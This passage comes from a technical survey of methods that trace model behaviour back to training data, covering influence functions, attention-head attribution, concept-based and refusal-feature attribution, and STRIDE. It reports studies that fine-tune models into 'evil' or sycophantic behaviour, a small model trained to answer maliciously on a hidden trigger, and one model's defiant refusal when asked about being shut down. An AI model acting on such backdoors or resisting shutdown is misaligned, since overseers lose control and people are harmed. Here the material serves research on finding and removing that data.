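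The individual effects were also small. An influence of 1 would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7, but scores above 0.1 were rare. No sequence reached 1 for the eight prompts that Grosse and colleagues plotted. The completions seem to have depended on many sequences together, so removing any one sequence would probably have changed little.

### From a layer to a single attention head

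*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a single unit. It is used to find which training examples made an attention head perform its function well, rather than which made a certain output likely.

Their main target is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. They also study previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one. To locate these heads, Chen and colleagues score every head at successive points in training. For induction, they show the model a random sequence twice and measure how much each head, while processing a token in the second copy, attends to the token that followed it in the first. The score stays near 0.1 early in training and then climbs quickly to between 0.4 and 0.5. They analyze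 only the period of this climb, because computing gradients for the whole training run would take too long.

The method then needs a probe, a differentiable measure of how well the head works. For an induction head, the probe uses random blocks of tokens repeated many times. At each position, it finds the previous occurrence of the current token and measures how strongly the head's output directly promotes the token that followed it. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token in random sequences.

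Next comes the restriction to the head's own parameters. An attention head has query and key matrices, which determine where it looks, and value and output matrices, which determine what it copies. A previous-token head's score uses only the first two, since the probe only concerns where the head looks. The influence of a training sequence z on the head is

I(z) = −∇_sub L(z)ᵀ · Ĥ_sub⁻¹ · ∇_sub f_probe(θ, D_probe)

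where θ is the full set of model parameters and "sub" marks the subset belonging to the head. L(z) is the model's loss on z, and ∇_sub L(z) is the gradient of that loss with respect to the head's parameters only. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. Ĥ_sub⁻¹ is the inverse of the head's curvature matrix, approximated with EK-FAC. D_probe is the set of test sequences, f_probe is the head's score on them, and ∇_sub f_probe shows how that score responds to each of the head's parameters.

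The minus sign is there because training on z moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. A positive I(z) therefore means that giving z more weight should strengthen the head. Multiplying I(z) by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues calculate this score for three blocks (the query and key matrices together, the value matrix, and the output matrix) and add the results. This ignores curvature between the blocks, just as layerwise scores ignore curvature between layers.

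In practice, the method multiplies the inverse curvature by the probe gradient once, then multiplies the result by each training gradient and ranks the training sequences by these products.

### Testing the ranking by retraining

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on four small models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the induction head in the smallest model, they ranked the 1,024,000 sequences from training steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. In one experiment they deleted these sequences by zeroing their gradients during training. In another they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. As controls, they deleted or duplicated the same number of random sequences.

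The selected sequences usually made up at most 10% of the window (about 12% when sequences were duplicated for the largest model's induction head) and a much smaller share of the whole corpus.

Deleting the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head's emergence, and duplicating them sped it up. The random controls had little effect. These results held for both types of head and all four sizes, so the scores identified training data that affected these heads.

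But the heads eventually reached comparable scores whether Chen and colleagues had deleted the sequences or duplicated them. Even when they masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably. The selected data therefore affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. The effect of removing data also depends on when one measures it. Deleting these sequences made a clear difference to the heads halfway through the window, but the difference might be close to zero at the end of training.

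The highest-ranked texts for induction heads were extremely repetitive, as expected for heads that copy repeated patterns. They included XML files with blocks of encoded data, program code, LaTeX, database rows, and repeated meaningless strings such as "Aczg". To test whether counting repetitions would have worked as well, Chen and colleagues used a control set that matched the selected data on repeated two- and three-token phrases, subject area and unpredictability. Inserting it strengthened the head less than inserting the selected sequences did. Data selected with a simpler probe, which measured only where the head attended and not what it copied, was also less effective.

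The scores were less specific to a single head than one might expect from the formula. In the 14-million-parameter model, sequences chosen for one induction head scored roughly ten times as high on other induction heads as on most other heads, and deleting or duplicating them changed the other induction heads too. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads grew weaker after an intervention while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. If other heads can compensate, removing training data may change one head greatly but the model's output only slightly.

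Chen and colleagues also found that the models' ability to use earlier text when predicting later text rose and fell with the induction heads. They present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt. The evidence is suggestive, but repetitive text could also teach a model other ways of using context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

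To put this to practical use, they had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text during training raised all four models' induction scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the window. The largest model gained more from the smallest model's patterns than from its own (9.8% against 2.6%), so a small model may be enough to find useful data for a larger one.

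They also ranked data for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, but did not retrain them because it would have taken too much computation. The top sequences contained repeated phrase templates, lists of similar words and tables of monthly values. The method can therefore run on larger models (the seven-billion-parameter one took 384 GPU-hours) and return plausible text, but these rankings provide no evidence that removing the text would affect the heads. The same applies to their preliminary rankings for sparse autoencoder features.

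Restricting influence to one head's parameters also leaves out indirect effects. Induction heads often rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A training sequence that improves only the previous-token head can make the induction head work better, but the induction head's score does not include this effect. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole chain of components, but decided this would make it hard to tell which head a sequence had affected directly.

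### The dispute over which layers to use

Many researchers want a single influence score for the whole model but lack the compute to use every parameter, so they calculate it from one layer, often the last. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued that the last layer is a poor choice because of what they call the cancellation effect.

If half the training examples push a parameter up and half push it down, the parameter barely moves during training. Yet every example has a large gradient on it and so receives a large influence score through it. Yeh and colleagues measure this cancellation by adding up the sizes of all the examples' gradients on a group of parameters, multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing by how far those parameters moved. They expected more cancellation in later layers because those layers use general features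 that many examples share.

They first tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. They computed scores with TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at saved points in training, without using curvature. The ratio was 1,863 in the first layer and 2,966 in the last. They then removed the training examples that supposedly helped a test prediction most, and retrained. On average, the model's score for the correct class fell by 0.077 when they chose examples using the first layer, 0.016 using the last, and 0.065 using all layers. Removing the examples that supposedly hurt the prediction most raised the score by 0.045 using the first layer and 0.046 using all layers. This experiment is therefore much better evidence against using the last layer alone than against using all layers.

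The first layer of a language model contains the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of any word it doesn't contain, so only words that appear in both the training text and the test text contribute to the score. The score reflects context as well as shared words, because the gradients pass back through all the higher layers. In one example, the word "not" gave a similarity of 0.34 between two sentences that used it as a negation, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only".

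Yeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect toxic comments, and removed between 10 and 100 of its 50,000 training examples. Removing examples chosen through the embeddings lowered the score for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for examples that TracIn chose through the last layer. With RoBERTa, a later model, choosing examples through the embeddings still worked better, but removing them lowered the score by only 0.030. They did not test the middle layers of either model. They limit their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce one classification score, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

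Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested more layers on four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on eight language tasks after corrupting some of the training data. They used influence scores from one group of layers to remove the 30% of examples that seemed least helpful, then retrained the model and measured its accuracy. They repeated each test with ten seeds.

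The embeddings did best for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, but groups of early or middle attention layers generally did best on the larger models. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst, usually the final classification layer. The cancellation ratio had little or no correlation (between −0.3 and 0.3) with accuracy. However, Vitel and Chhabra measured cancellation at a single point in training, while Yeh and colleagues added it up over many points.

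Vitel and Chhabra also prove that a parameter with extreme cancellation can improve influence scores. Suppose a clean example has a gradient of +1 on a parameter and a mislabelled one has a gradient of −1. The gradients cancel, so the parameter doesn't change. But multiplying each by a test example's gradient of +1 gives +1 and −1, which perfectly separates the clean example from the mislabelled one. The proof only shows that this can happen, so the case against using the cancellation ratio as a general guide depends on the experiments.

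The best layer also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. The standard approach averages them over many test examples, so a few very large scores can dominate. They also tried letting each test example vote for the training examples that seemed least helpful to it. On Mistral 7B, voting moved TracIn with the final classification layer from twelfth place to joint first. The last layer's poor reputation may therefore be partly due to averaging rather than the layer itself.

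The two groups also measured different things. Yeh and colleagues removed up to 100 examples (more on their largest dataset) and checked a single prediction, which is close to measuring a removal effect. Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of the data and checked overall accuracy, which mainly tests whether a method can find bad data. A layer could be good for one purpose and poor for the other. Grosse and colleagues found influence throughout the network, so the safest choice, if computation allows, is to use all the layers or compare several groups of layers on the intended task.

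Results were least encouraging for Llama-3.2 1B, where no method or layer group beat removing examples at random, even when the scores correctly identified many of the corrupted examples. Choosing a better layer can't help much if the influence estimates don't predict the effects of retraining.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

By 2020, researchers had found that influence functions often did a poor job of predicting the results of retraining neural networks, and Basu and colleagues had called them "fragile". *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch to five sources.

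Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from the one the original model reached, whereas an influence function covers only small movements from the trained parameters. Damping also holds the parameters close to their old values. And if the original training stopped early, retraining until convergence changes the model even when no example is removed. The other two sources are approximation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and one from inverting the curvature matrix imprecisely. In experiments on neural networks, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining.

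Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity that these functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To remove example z from a model with trained parameters θˢ, the PBRF finds the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n)·Σ D_i(θ, θˢ) − (1/n)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

The Bregman divergence D_i measures how far the model's prediction on training example i has moved. For the squared-error loss ½(θ − x)², it is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises moving the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a model that has become worse on z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

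The mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10 shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose training stopped early, at 4 instead of 5. If we remove the 10 and continue training until convergence, the output falls to 3.33, a change of −0.67. But continuing with all four numbers would have raised it to 5, so the removal itself accounts for −1.67. The PBRF without damping gives −2 and the influence function gives −1.5, both closer to −1.67 than the before-and-after change of −0.67. Bae and colleagues make the general point that the effect of extra training is a nuisance when the goal is to understand one example.

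For several networks trained on handwritten digits, they deleted randomly chosen examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three alternatives.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with retraining from the trained model | Correlation with the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
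| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions agree strongly with the PBRF, but their correlations with retraining vary so much that they look mostly like noise. Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, and deleting one random example usually has a tiny effect that variation between training runs can hide. The *LoRIF* experiment, which averaged over 50 seeds, found correlations of about 0.4 with retraining. Influence functions therefore seem to predict true removal effects to some extent, but much less well than their agreement with the PBRF might suggest.

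The PBRF has since become a standard reply to the objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a response. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped Gauss-Newton version as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than a rough approximation to the original formula. This justifies the calculation but doesn't make it better at predicting the result of retraining without certain documents, which is what someone estimating the effect of removal needs to know.

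The same problem affects how researchers test new methods. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against the PBRF because retraining large models took too much compute, and they did not test how well the PBRF reflects training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the PBRF as its reference when estimating the influence of groups of examples. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, the straight-line approximation became much worse and the gap between starting points also grew. A good match with the PBRF is therefore especially weak evidence that a method can estimate the effect of removing a large group.

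Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss complex events in training, such as the formation of new circuits (groups of components that work together). Chen and colleagues showed through retraining that influence scores can still be useful here, since the scores identified data that made induction heads form earlier or later. But they computed the scores while the heads were forming, and they tested whether the highest-ranked data mattered, not whether the size of each score was right. Local estimates may be good enough to find data that speeds up a change already under way, even if they can't predict whether the change would happen without that data.

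Results on other tasks have also been weak. According to Vitel and Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods performed poorly on language models when used to find harmful data, identify an example's class or detect backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the training data). Li and colleagues blamed errors in the inverse curvature, uncertain convergence and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Vitel and Chhabra reply that those experiments averaged scores over all layers by default, and that using better layers and voting could improve performance. Their results make this plausible for some models, but their methods still failed to beat random removal on Llama. Better ways of combining scores also would not fix a weak link between parameters and behaviour.

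### Attribution when only the final model is available

People who download a model often have no record of how it was trained. They may not know the order of the data or have parameters saved earlier in training, and they can't retrain the model in the same way. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that in this case one should ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed during training.

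They propose measuring this by training the model further from its final parameters. Further training can change a model even if the data stays the same, as the example with four numbers showed, so they adjust the results and average them. They show that existing gradient-based methods, including influence functions, can all be understood as approximations to this measurement.

Wei and colleagues compared the approximations with actual further training on tabular, image and text data. Methods that use only gradients were sometimes very accurate, but their accuracy fell as the further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but, surprisingly, gave worse approximations overall. Correcting for curvature therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate, even when the goal is only to predict small changes to the finished model.

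Sensitivity can also differ greatly from a removal effect. Suppose a document taught a model a fact early in training and many later documents repeated it. By the end, the model predicts the fact confidently, so the first document has almost no gradient and further training on it changes very little. The gradient could be just as small if the document were the only source of the fact and the model had memorised it, but retraining without the document would then remove the fact entirely. The final parameters alone may not be enough to distinguish these two cases. Methods that differentiate through the training run can follow an example's effect from the step where the model saw it, but they require the training record, which is missing here.

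## Attribution through learned features and concepts

An influence score depends on which quantity the researcher measures. Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of one completion, and Chen and colleagues measured how well an attention head performed its function. A researcher can also measure how strongly the model represents a concept, such as malice or flattery, and look for the training examples that strengthened that representation.

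The activations at one layer form a vector a. Many concepts roughly correspond to a direction v in the space of these vectors, and a concept's activation on an input is then v·a. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 2), the concept's activation is 2.2. The direction can come from a linear probe (a simple classifier that separates activations on texts with the concept from those on texts without it) or from a sparse autoencoder feature.

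Concepts are worth tracing mainly because no single text captures a general behaviour. A model can flatter people in many ways, and the gradient for one flattering reply also reflects its topic, names and phrasing. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a standard word-matching search rivalled or beat influence methods at finding the training texts behind a fact. The same problem arises with images. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) traces individual styles and objects in generated pictures, because an artist with a copyright complaint usually cares about those rather than the whole image.

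### Replacing the test gradient

Concept Influence changes one part of the influence function. Write f_v(x) = v·a(x) for the concept's activation on a test input x. Using the gradient of f_v in place of the gradient of a text's loss gives

estimated removal effect on the concept ≈ (1/n)·∇f_v(x)·H⁻¹g

where g is still the gradient of the loss on the training example. If the result is negative, removing the example should weaken the concept.

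The method still needs test inputs, because a parameter's effect on the concept depends on the input. Kowal and colleagues sample replies from the fine-tuned model, use another language model to find those that show the trait most strongly, and average the gradients over the top few. A concept's activation at layer 20 depends only on parameters up to layer 20, so the score does not measure how a training example changes later layers' use of the concept.

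Computing g for every training example is slow. Some scores need no gradients and take much less compute, and Kowal and colleagues show how to derive them from Concept Influence through a series of simplifications.

First, replace the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix, which leaves the product of the two gradients. By the chain rule, this product equals

vᵀ·M·∇ₐL(z), with M = J_x·J_zᵀ

Here ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the layer's activations, and J_x and J_z contain the derivatives of each activation with respect to each parameter on the test input and the training example, respectively. M therefore describes how pushing the activations on the training example affects the activations on the test input.

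The next step also replaces M with the identity, so the push carries over unchanged. This is a strong assumption. For a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, M is the identity multiplied by the dot product of the training input and the test input, so replacing M with the identity treats every training input as equally similar to the test input.

This leaves v·∇ₐL(z). Training moves activations against this gradient, roughly from those for the model's own answer towards those for the training answer. Substituting the difference between these two sets of activations gives the projection difference, which measures how much more of the concept the training answer contains than the model's own answer. Dropping the model's own answer gives the vector filter, which is the concept's activation on the training example.

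Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations to Concept Influence. That is a fair description of the derivation, but the derivation doesn't bound the error, and its last two steps are substitutions chosen for speed. The vector filter also ignores what the model already does. It gives a highly malicious training answer a high score even when the model would have given the same answer anyway, so that training on it would change the model little. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, comparing examples by both their activations and the gradients of those activations.

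| Method | Needs parameter gradients? | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | No | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | No | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | Yes | 1,161 seconds |

The times for the last two methods exclude estimating and inverting the curvature, so the vector filter's speed advantage is larger than the 20-fold difference in the table.

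### Removing the data behind a bad trait

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, is a natural test for these methods because the responsible data may share no words with the bad behaviour. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by estimated influence on an "evil" or "sycophantic" direction, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained. A language model then scored the new model's replies from 0 to 100 for the trait.

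Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model more "evil" than one trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and both traits.

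The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, and much worse when it didn't. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data, but on the mathematics data the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This makes sense because a wrong sum isn't overtly evil, so its activation along the "evil" direction is a poor guide to what the model will learn from it. A gradient can still pick up the effect of training on it.

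Kowal and colleagues also tried to describe what the influential examples had in common. They grouped the training data using sparse autoencoder features and added up the influence in each group. For a reply recommending violent revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups chosen by Concept Influence also reduced the trait more. However, the autoencoder came from a different model, Gemma 3, so its features serve here only to sort the texts, and the result doesn't show that Qwen has matching components.

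A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, in which 2% to 3% of the content is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which needed the least compute, gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Part of this improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small fractions of the data, though within the margin of error, and better above 10%.

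These experiments retrain on the remaining data, so they show directly that the rankings identify groups of examples whose removal reduces the trait. They do not show that a score predicts the size of the reduction. For large language models, all the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and retraining is practical.

### From labelled features to refusals

A single direction can show which examples strengthened a concept, but many behaviours depend on several concepts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fit a simple formula that uses sparse autoencoder features to predict whether a model will refuse a request. They then estimate how each fine-tuning example changes the formula's coefficients. Their method is meant for behaviours whose components nobody has identified, because the Mechanistic Data Attribution it extends, which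 Chen and colleagues applied to attention heads, requires a known component.

The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its sparse autoencoder has 12,288 features at layer 10, and Habibi and colleagues kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. A language model wrote a label for each. The formula is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

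W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds the 75 activations for one prompt, Y holds the log-probability that the model's reply begins "I can't", and W holds the 75 coefficients.

A fine-tuning example can change the coefficients W by changing how strongly the features activate (ΔX) or by changing the probability of refusal (ΔY). With one feature, one prompt and no penalty, the coefficient is y/x. If the activation x is 2 and the refusal score y is 4, the coefficient is 2. A training step could raise it to 2.5 by raising the refusal score to 5 or by lowering the activation to 1.6. Separating the two routes is useful because in the second case the coefficient rises even though the model refuses no more often than before.

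For each example, Habibi and colleagues take one training step, run the model again on all the test prompts, and measure the changes in activations and refusal probabilities. With U = XᵀX + λI, the change in the coefficients is approximately

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU·W)

where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX. The example's overall score is the dot product of ΔW and W, which is positive if the step reinforces the existing formula. This measures the effect of one added training step, which may differ from the removal effect.

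Half of the 200 fine-tuning examples scored were refusals of harmful requests, and half were helpful answers to harmless ones. In the formula fitted to harmful prompts, one feature, labelled as requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, had a coefficient of about −3, so it predicted compliance. All 200 examples moved this coefficient towards refusal, and the refusals moved it further than the helpful answers did. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activation by similar amounts, but the refusals raised the probability of "I can't" more.

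Single examples often affected features unrelated to their content. An example refusing to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" raised the coefficient of a violence feature by 0.30, but also raised that of the religious and ethnic feature by 0.53 and lowered that of a copyright feature by 0.13.

The formula is a weak model of refusal. On held-out prompts mixing harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its coefficients can also be misleading. The largest positive one in the main fit belongs to a feature that is negatively correlated with refusal. Habibi and colleagues explain this as a correction for the negative coefficients elsewhere in the formula.

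The formula's lack of a constant term may be another cause. The activations can't be negative, and the formula predicts refusal whenever its output is above about −28, so a prompt that activated none of the 75 features would score 0 and count as a refusal. The formula needs large negative coefficients just to reach the normal range of outputs, so a feature might receive one partly because it is often active.

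Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and on two filtered sets. For one set, an automatic rule removed 86 examples whose scores contradicted their labels. For the other, two of the researchers reviewed 48 suspicious refusals by hand and removed 34 that had moved no relevant feature in the right direction. A language model judged the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

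| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic filter (114 left) | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Hand-checked filter (166 left) | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Training on the hand-checked filtered set raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points (nine prompts) over training on the full set, but the original model was still slightly more accurate overall. The smaller share of refusals in the training data is a simpler explanation that fits the gain equally well. Refusals made up 50% of the full set, about 46% after automatic filtering and 40% after the hand-checked filter, and the number of harmless prompts refused also fell at each step. Removing 34 refusals at random might have worked just as well. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control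 and used only one seed.

### Imitating training on subsets

Attribution methods can also use activation space without relying on named features. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss on an ordinary test text, but uses changes in activations to avoid computing gradients for billions of parameters.

Dagli and colleagues first assign the training examples to many overlapping subsets. For each subset, they train a steering operator, a small add-on that reads the activations at one layer of the frozen model and shifts its output. The training objective has three terms, which reward better predictions on the subset, penalise changes to predictions on other data, and encourage the effects of different operators to add up. For a new test text, they apply each operator in turn and record how much the loss falls.

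They then work backwards from subsets to examples. If y lists the loss reductions and M records which examples belong to which subsets, they look for influences w that make

½·‖y − Mw‖² + λ·‖w‖₁

as small as possible. The second term adds up the absolute influences, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

A small case shows why this can work with fewer subsets than examples. Suppose each of six training examples is in a different pair of four subsets. If only the operators for subsets 1 and 3 reduce the loss, by 0.2 each, the likely source is the one example in both. But if all four reduce it by 0.2, the source could be the examples in pairs 1–3 and 2–4, 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–4 and 2–3, which would all fit the measurements equally well. Sparse recovery therefore depends on only a few examples mattering. In the largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million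 pieces of training text, which should be enough in theory if about 50 pieces matter and their effects add up exactly.

The table compares STRIDE with other methods on language models trained from scratch. It gives each method's LDS, averaged over 500 test texts, and its running time for the largest model. LoGRA is an influence function that uses compressed gradients. AirRep trains a text encoder to predict the effects of training on subsets, GTE is a general-purpose text encoder, and TF-IDF only matches words.

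| Method | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116.1 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every model size and took far less time than AirRep or LoGRA, although the hours for those two are extrapolated from partial runs. All the scores are low. STRIDE's score for the largest model had a standard deviation of 0.131 across test texts, so its predictions were close to useless for some of them. Noise between training runs could explain part of this, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

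On fine-tuned models, STRIDE led on two of four datasets, Alpaca (0.243 against 0.226 for AirRep) and Tulu (0.161 against 0.151). AirRep led on FLAN (0.211 against 0.193) and SafeRLHF (0.461 against 0.400). The influences STRIDE recovered here were also much less sparse. On Alpaca, a typical test text had nearly 17,000 influential pieces of training text, while the theory assumes only a few dozen.

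The operators' training uses no retrained models, although parts of the paper describe them as fitted to the results of retraining. An operator learns to predict a subset better, starting from a model already trained on that subset. Only retraining can establish whether this imitates the effect of removing the subset, and the LDS results suggest that it does so weakly.

Other checks gave mixed results. On small image and tabular models, removing STRIDE's top-ranked examples and retraining usually lowered the probability of the original answer much more than removing random examples did. For the language models, Dagli and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked texts and compared the change in log-probability with the change from a step on random texts. The differences were tiny, between −0.0125 and +0.0055. By their formula, a negative value means the selected texts raised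 the probability less than random ones did, yet they treat negative values as success.

Because STRIDE starts from a particular text, it can also return the superficial matches that concept-based methods are designed to avoid. For example, OLMo-2-7B gave a defiant refusal when completing a sentence about humans shutting it down, and one of the top-ranked training texts was advice to contractors about a US government shutdown.

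### When the feature is the wrong target

Concept Influence and Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution both depend on the chosen direction or feature capturing the intended concept. If it doesn't, even an accurate calculation can identify the wrong training data.

A direction learned from examples can also capture other traits those examples share. If most of the malicious replies used to find an "evil" direction are also angry, the trace may return angry but harmless texts. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) notes this problem and adds that a model may encode a concept in a way that no single direction captures. Sparse autoencoders can help, but a direction learned from their features may be unreliable if the autoencoder reconstructs the relevant activations poorly.

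Feature labels can also be misleading. One feature in the refusal formula activates on requests for conspiracy theories, but also on requests to write subject lines for corporate emails. The regression gives the feature a single coefficient, so an example about emails could appear to change how the model handles conspiracy theories. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. One feature can match several concepts, and one concept can match several features, so the best label for a feature may name a concept that another feature captures better.

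A concept can also be split across several features. Suppose a model's flattery consists of praising people's writing (feature A) and agreeing with their opinions (feature B). If removing a document would lower A by 0.3 and raise B by 0.3, a trace through A alone makes the document look like a major cause of flattery, even though the total wouldn't change. The same trace misses every document that affects only B. Another autoencoder, trained with more features or a different seed, may divide the concept differently and so produce a different ranking of documents. Adding the traces for A and B would work in this simple case. In a real model, however, later layers combine features nonlinearly, and Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, warn that influence doesn't divide neatly into a sum over features.

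Habibi and colleagues did the most to check their features. Two people gave 25 of the labels an average rating of about 0.76 out of 1, and the researchers re-examined any feature that turned out to matter. When they ablated a "refusal direction" at layer 10, the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts, and when they added it, the model refused 15 of 16 harmless ones. This is good evidence that the layer matters for refusal, but it doesn't show that the 75 features do. The features also came from the model before fine-tuning, so they would miss anything new it learned.

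Their formula also depended on the prompts used to fit it. Fitting it to two large, overlapping sets of harmful prompts produced similar rankings of the fine-tuning examples (a correlation of 0.86). With three random sets of 2,000 prompts, any two fits agreed on the sign of only 77% to 80% of the coefficients. The choice of prompts could even change whether refusals or helpful answers seemed to reinforce the formula more, based on the overall scores.

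Kowal and colleagues used a less direct test of their directions. They retrained the model and judged its replies. If the "evil" direction had mostly measured anger, removing the top-ranked examples should have done less to make the replies benign. They also tried to find the right feature without knowing the concept in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to respond maliciously to a hidden trigger, then used crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders, to compare its features before and after. Tracing the new features separated the malicious training examples from the benign ones with an average precision of about 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. That is impressive for a search that used no knowledge of the trigger. However, the model was tiny, the two kinds of text were very different, and they didn't retrain the model without the examples they found.

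STRIDE doesn't rely on labels that could be wrong, but its results still depend on the choice of layer. Moving the operators from a late layer to one about a third of the way through the network roughly halved the LDS, from 0.16–0.18 to 0.08–0.09.

Retraining can show that a feature was badly chosen only if the researcher measures the behaviour as well as the feature. In the flattery example, removing the document and retraining would lower feature A as predicted, but the model would flatter people as much as before.

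## Following each example through the training run

Influence functions computed at the final parameters ignore the updates that produced them. The alternative is to follow the training run. Each update changes the model's predictions slightly, so a final prediction equals the untrained model's prediction plus the changes from all the updates. An update is a sum of terms from the examples in its batch, and it moves every parameter by a known amount. Each change in the prediction can therefore be split by training example and by component.

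A model that predicts wx starts with w = 0 and trains with a step size of 0.5 on a loss of half the squared error. It takes one step on the example (1, 1) and then one on (1, 3). At first the model predicts 0 where the answer is 1, so w rises by half the error, to 0.5. The next prediction is 2.5 too low, so w rises by another 1.25. The trained model predicts 1.75 at x = 1, of which the first example contributed 0.5 and the second 1.25.

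### From an approximate sum to an exact one

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a general version of this sum for training with infinitely small steps. The final prediction for an input x is

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ · (∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)) dt

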